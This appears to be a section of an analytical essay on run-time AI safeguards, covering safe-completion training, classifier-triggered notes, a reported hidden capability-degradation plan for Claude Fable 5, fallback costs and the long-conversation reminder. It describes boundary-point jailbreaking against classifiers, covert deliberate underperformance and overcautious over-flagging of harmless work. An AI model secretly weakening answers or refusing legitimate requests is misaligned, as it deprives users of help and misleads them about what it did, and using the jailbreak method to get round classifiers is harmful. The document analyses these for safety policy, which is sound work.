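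*Let Them Down Easy!* tested nine models in 2025 and found that they rarely gave partial answers on their own. It also examined six reward models, which score answers during training. These often ranked the partial answer last, and several ranked the direct refusal first when the motive was malicious. Ordinary training could therefore steer a model away from partial answers, though a low score is reasonable for an answer that is vague on purpose. OpenAI's reward steers models toward partial answers instead. By 2026, the models that Uppaal and colleagues tested were reframing most dual-use requests. This suggests that partial answers have become more common, although that study and *Let Them Down Easy!* used different requests and categories.

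### What training and triggered notes can each do

A model with safe-completion training needs no classifier at run time. It applies the same care to every request, including those a classifier would have missed. It can also assess its answer while writing it, whereas a triggered system such as Guardian-as-an-Advisor assesses the request before there is an answer. The model receives no warning that a particular user looks suspicious, so it doesn't risk treating a false positive as proof. Developers who use the model in their own products don't have to add anything, because the training is already built in.

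The drawback is that changing the behavior means changing the model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the version of ChatGPT's default model from 15 August 2025 with an update launched on 3 October. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update, which improved the model's responses to people in distress. We can't infer the training time from the seven weeks between the versions, but a provider has to test a new model on everything else it does before releasing it. A note is only text, so if scammers start using a new kind of payroll fraud in the morning, a provider could add a line about it to flagged requests by the evening and remove it the next day if it causes too many refusals. The speed is also a risk, because a hurried note may get little testing.

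A note can also give the model information about the account that training can't supply, such as a fraud warning from last week or proof that the account's owner runs security drills for a bank.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to guide a model at run time without a written note. The method steers the model while it answers, keeping its refusals but shaping them toward explanations and constructive alternatives. The payroll manager would still not get an email, but the refusal would be more helpful.

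The two approaches can be combined, and Uppaal and colleagues' work suggests where a note might still help a trained model. They showed each model the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely and asked whether the right response was an unrestricted answer, a constrained one or a refusal. Some models often chose the unrestricted answer, which means they hadn't recognized the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose a constrained answer or a refusal, even though it had given unsafe detail the first time.

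A classifier's flag could give a model of the first kind the information it lacks, that a request is risky. GPT-5.4 usually detected the risk itself, so a bare flag would add little. An instruction to decide on the type of response before writing, or to leave out a named part, might help more because it addresses the step where the model failed. Such an instruction doesn't require a classifier, and PrimeGuard's results on Mistral 7B suggest that reconsidering every request can work better than trusting the flag, though it makes everyday answers somewhat worse. Neither OpenAI nor Uppaal and colleagues tested a safe-completion model with and without a note, so we don't know how much adding one would help.

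## Incidents: hidden guidance, visible fallback and reminders that misfired

The partial answers in *Let Them Down Easy!* were deliberately vague and didn't say so, but their recipients were study participants with assigned motives. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would quietly weaken some of the answers it gave its own customers, then withdrew the plan within days. A year earlier, some users had complained that the long-conversation reminder, another kind of added text, made Claude cold and suspicious.

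### The hidden safeguard on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. According to the launch post, as quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), the model's classifiers covered three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). If a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, would answer it instead, and the user would see a notice.

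A fourth safeguard, mentioned only in the 319-page system card, covered requests on frontier model development, such as how to build the software that trains a very large model or how to design chips for that training. Anthropic added it because it worried that Fable 5 would help other companies build powerful AI systems without matching safeguards. Its terms of service already ban using Claude to develop competing models, but the ban would not stop the companies most willing to break it.

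For these requests, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively, and the user would see no notice. The original wording, which Willison (2026) reproduced in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, named three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text that the model reads. Steering vectors push the model's hidden states in a chosen direction, much as Lee and colleagues' refusal switch did. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small part of the model or a small addition to it. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

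Researchers began to object within hours, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". They were reacting to a paragraph in a document, because users had no way to recognize a weakened answer.

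By 11 June, Anthropic had apologized and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests on frontier model development would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as other flagged requests already did. Anthropic revised the system card the same day. The new arrangement was at first in effect only briefly, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

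### The same mechanism with a different purpose

Changing the prompt of a flagged request is a form of soft gating. But a caution instruction should keep the response as useful as possible to an honest user, while Anthropic's hidden safeguard was meant to make the response less useful.

The cost model from the theory section shows why this difference matters. Suppose a weakened answer is 40% less useful to everyone who receives it. A company breaking the rules then keeps 60% of the help, so *r* is 0.6. A student flagged by mistake loses 40%, so *d* is 0.4. The sum is 1 however much the system weakens the answer. By that measure, weakening all answers equally is no better than refusing flagged requests at random. Any advantage must come from an accurate classifier or from the secrecy.

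The episode is therefore poor evidence against caution instructions that aim to add care. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has a more relevant result. Fable 5 behaved appropriately throughout 58% of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm without a system prompt, and throughout 96% with the claude.ai prompt, which Anthropic had updated to correct specific faults. The margins of error are wide (14 and 6 percentage points), and the comparison tests the whole system prompt, not just the updates. Still, the improvement is large, and it came from text that users don't see in the chat.

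The system card also reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, which Anthropic describes as apparent distress. The launched version caused no measurable increase in signs of distress. Anthropic doesn't say which of the three methods caused the failures, so we can't tell whether added text would cause them too. But a provider that changes a model at run time should check for effects outside the behavior it wants to change.

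### The argument for hiding a safeguard

Anthropic explained its original decision in the post announcing the reversal, which Willison (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be made robust, which takes time. It said a hidden safeguard could have a narrower target, which allowed a quick release of the model with very few false positives.

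Probing works because attackers can learn from a notice whether an attempt succeeded. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* gives the example of boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK's AI Security Institute. It starts with many versions of a prompt, keeps the ones that the classifier misses, changes them slightly and tries again. If the only sign of a flag is a slightly worse answer, the method gets much less information about which versions the classifier missed.

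The scammer in the theory section improved his chances by rephrasing his request after each failure. If he thinks a weakened answer is the best the model can do, he may stop after one try. Secrecy can therefore keep *r* from rising, which is the strongest reason for it.

The same point explains the narrower target. If attackers can find the edge of what a classifier flags, the provider has to set that edge well short of anything dangerous, so the classifier flags more harmless requests. Anthropic's reversal had this drawback, and a spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the new classifiers.

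Tests of Fable 5's visible cyber safeguards give some idea of how much probing achieves. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about five days on boundary-point jailbreaking against very similar safeguards. It got some answers to single questions but found no universal jailbreak (one that works on most or all cyber tasks). The AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single questions about attacks in a few hours, and extended it to some multi-step tasks in about two more days. In a public contest with about 100,000 attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak. However, contestants couldn't go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, which made probing harder for them than it might be for a real attacker.

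Visible safeguards can hold up for days against skilled testers, at least on long tasks. Anthropic's claim that these safeguards take longer to build is plausible, but then the argument for secrecy depends largely on the release date. Anthropic could have released Fable 5 later or accepted more false positives at first, and it chose the latter after people objected.

The essay also raises the question of why Anthropic left its cyber and biology safeguards visible if hidden ones work better, since misuse in those fields could do more damage. One answer is that a secretly weakened response can be dangerous there. If a hospital's security team asks Fable 5 to look for flaws in the hospital's software and the model deliberately does a poor search, the team may conclude that the software is safe. If the model refused, the team would at least know to try another tool.

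### The argument for telling the user

The essay's first objection to secrecy is that users can't report mistakes that are hidden from them. According to its author, Anthropic's earlier classifiers flagged too many harmless requests and became more accurate partly because users complained. Anthropic could review a sample of flagged requests itself, but its staff wouldn't always know what a researcher was trying to do. The company would also have less reason to fix errors that nobody noticed.

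A reader commented under the essay that, after the reversal, he asked Fable 5 to check the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper and correct any errors, and the system switched him to Opus 4.8. The answer was good enough that he wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice. He lost little that time, but he learned that the classifier had flagged ordinary academic work, and he could tell others.

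A second objection is that secrecy makes every answer near the boundary doubtful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system flags 5% of a safety researcher's requests. Flagged requests get a bad answer half the time and other requests 10% of the time. If the researcher gets a bad answer, the chance that the system weakened it is then about 21%:

0.05 × 0.5 / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.21

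For someone whose requests are flagged at the average rate of 0.03%, the same calculation gives about 0.15%. Most users could ignore the possibility, but people who work near the boundary would have to consider it each time, even if the system had never flagged them. The author reports that almost none of his friends in safety research could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, and that this made them very hesitant to use Fable 5.

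Third, nobody outside Anthropic could see whether it was extending the safeguard to more kinds of research. If it had, users might have noticed the model getting worse without knowing why. Anthropic did publish the policy, and the system card estimated the safeguard's reach. But the launch post told users they would be informed whenever the classifiers redirected a request and didn't mention the one safeguard that gave no notice, so anyone who read only that post would have had the wrong idea.

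Commenters also disagreed about whether secrecy would deceive the labs it was aimed at. One argued that a determined foreign lab would study the pattern of weak answers and treat them as refusals, while ordinary users would be deceived. Another replied that a lab that had never seen the model's full performance would have nothing to compare the answers with. However, a lab could test Fable 5 on problems the lab had already solved, which most individual users would not do.

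Some critics would have objected to a visible restriction too, so the size of the outcry doesn't measure how much people minded the secrecy alone. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would use its best model for AI research while limiting everyone else's use of it. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. By contrast, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, says the restriction was legitimate but the secrecy was a serious mistake.

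How far these objections apply to a caution instruction depends partly on whether the user can see its effect. If the payroll manager's request triggers one and he gets an email with a note that the login page is missing, he can see most of what happened and report a mistake. If he gets a blander email with no explanation, he can't. He is then in the same position as a researcher given a weakened answer, even though the provider meant well and the instruction's purpose affects how much he loses.

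A provider can notify users without revealing the classifier's reasoning. Anthropic's API now returns the category of a blocked request, such as cybersecurity. But an attacker can still learn from this that an attempt failed, which is all the information boundary-point jailbreaking needs. A provider could instead delay the notice, for example by listing flagged requests in a weekly account summary. Honest users could still report errors, but attackers would have to wait for the summary to learn from each attempt.

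### What fallback costs harmless users

How often the system falls back depends heavily on what people ask. Natural 20's *Mythos 5 just got released* reports Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions on average. In the system card, Anthropic reports that 20.9% of trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of realistic programming tasks in a command-line window, fell back. When investigators tried to get harmful help, over half of the conversations fell back. These rates cannot be compared directly with the 0.03% for the hidden safeguard, which was a share of traffic on one subject.

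If 4% of sessions fell back and 0.1% of all sessions were harmful, at least 97.5% of those that fell back would be harmless. Anthropic intends some of these harmless sessions to fall back, because it blocks dual-use security work.

The next table shows how much the fallback reduced quality on four tests of ordinary computer work. Mythos 5 ran without the extra classifiers, and Fable 5 ran with them.

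| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5, with fallback | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 95.5% | 95.0% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder repairs) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

On the first three tests, Fable 5 did about as well as the model without the classifiers. On Terminal-Bench it lost 3.7 points overall. If the trials that didn't fall back went as well as they did for Mythos 5, the ones that did fall back lost about 18 points on average. That is much more than the 5.3-point gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on the whole test. Switching models mid-task may do extra damage, because once a classifier fired, Opus 4.8 had to finish work that another model had started. But with 445 trials per model, chance could explain much of the 3.7-point loss.

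The stronger model isn't available for some harmless work. ProgramBench asks a model to rebuild a program from its compiled version and its manual. Anthropic reports no separate score for Fable 5 because the cyber classifiers block this kind of task. Mythos 5 scored 84% to 93% and Opus 4.8 scored 79% to 88%, so someone with a legitimate reason to do such work would get a model that scores around five points lower.

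Anthropic's over-refusal figures don't capture these losses, because a request that Opus 4.8 answers after a fallback doesn't count as a refusal, even though the quality drops. The figures are more useful as a rough measure of the system prompt's effect. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests about sensitive subjects through the API without a system prompt, compared with 0.49% on claude.ai. It gave harmful help on 3.06% of harmful requests through the API without a system prompt, compared with 1.49% on claude.ai.

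For the harms Anthropic is most worried about, fallback looks worthwhile. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a complete working exploit in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. If harm were proportional to that success rate, an attacker caught by the classifier would keep about a tenth of the benefit, so *r* would be about 0.1. Based on the Terminal-Bench scores, *d* would be between about 0.06 (the general gap between the models) and 0.2 (the estimated loss in trials that fell back), so *r* + *d* would be far below 1 in either case. These figures come from different tests, and they leave out attacks that the classifier misses or catches late. In a test of exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 steps.

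The fallback is a good trade because the weaker model is much worse at attacks and only slightly worse at ordinary programming. But Opus 4.8 can surely write a convincing phishing message, so falling back to it for the payroll email would barely limit a scammer or the manager. Either would in effect get a plain answer with a notice. A caution instruction is more likely to help there because it can get the model to treat the email and the login page differently, which switching models can't do.

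By default, Anthropic blocks a flagged API request and returns the reason, but developers can switch on automatic fallback or build something similar. A manager who uses Fable 5 through another company's product may therefore have a request blocked that claude.ai would have answered with Opus 4.8. Users on either route would also find it hard to predict whether a request will be flagged. One outside tester, ALICE, found that the cyber safeguards blocked borderline dual-use requests inconsistently.

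Anthropic admitted at launch that it had put robustness and coverage ahead of precision in order to release the model sooner. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined the company the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". In Fable 5.1, which followed in September, Anthropic still aimed to block the same risky dual-use exchanges but allowed some searching for vulnerabilities, as it already did for Opus 5. The update therefore narrowed the rule as well as making the classifier more accurate. When Anthropic improves the weaker model used for fallbacks, harmless users and attackers both lose less by being switched to it.

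### The long-conversation reminder

Anthropic's current system prompts describe the long-conversation reminder as a memory aid that Claude can disregard when it isn't relevant. The version that drew complaints in 2025 seems to have done more, judging by copies that users posted. Those copies begin with concern for the person's wellbeing and tell Claude not to encourage self-destructive behavior. They also tell it not to open a reply by praising a question or idea, and to avoid emojis unless the user asks for them.

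*The long conversation problem*, an opinion piece in UX Magazine, describes further instructions to evaluate the user's thinking critically and watch for symptoms of mental illness. The author complains that Claude dropped its collaborative tone and treated a long conversation as suspicious in itself. The piece compares this to a restaurant manager announcing over an intercom that a customer has stayed too long and that the waiter should stop being friendly.

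The article's summary is harsher in places than the copied text. It lists an order to stop acknowledging that the user's ideas are valuable, but the copies only forbid *starting* a reply with praise. The reported instructions are also fairly sensible individually, because a model that flatters people or plays along with a delusion can do real harm, and this may be most likely in long conversations.

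The reminders seem to misfire because of what triggers them. Codependent AI's *The truth about long conversation reminders*, a blog post by users who strongly dislike the reminders, says the system adds one when a conversation passes a certain length or a classifier flags something. Length is weak evidence that a user is unwell. A manager who has exchanged forty messages about a security drill would get the same instructions as someone in a crisis.

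If only one in a thousand long conversations involved a serious problem, even the better caution would raise the expected loss per thousand from 100 to 230, based on the example losses in the theory section. The true share could be higher, and the harms are different in kind. But if the trigger doesn't distinguish the people at risk, the main model has to, and it can do so only if the note allows it to ignore instructions that don't fit. In its current description of the reminder, Anthropic includes that permission but doesn't say whether the complaints led to it.

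The reminder didn't appear in the chat, but UX Magazine says users could read Claude reacting to it in the reasoning that the app displays before an answer. They learned that someone had told Claude to watch them, but not why. With Fable 5, users objected because they would get no sign of the intervention. Seeing a sign of this one made matters worse for some users, because Anthropic had written the text for the model. A short notice written for the user, such as "Claude checks its approach in long conversations", might have caused less offense.

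Complaints like these are good evidence that a failure can happen, especially when several people describe the same change of tone and share matching copies of the text. They don't show how often it happens, because people whose conversations went well had no reason to write about the reminder, and neither did people who became more careful because of it. Complaints would instead underrepresent the failures of a hidden safeguard, since few people would complain however often it failed. Measuring the rate requires controlled tests such as McCauley and colleagues'.

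It can also be hard to tell whether a reminder caused the behavior. In 2026, hundreds of users reported that Claude was telling them to drink water or go to sleep, sometimes in the morning (Noqta, 2026). Noqta attributes this to wellbeing instructions in the system prompt and the long-conversation reminder. Sam McAllister of Anthropic called the behavior "a bit of a character tic" and said the company hoped to fix it "in future models", which suggests that he saw training as the cause. Anthropic could check by replaying the affected conversations with and without the reminder. If Claude still told users to go to sleep in the morning without the reminder, rewriting it wouldn't help.
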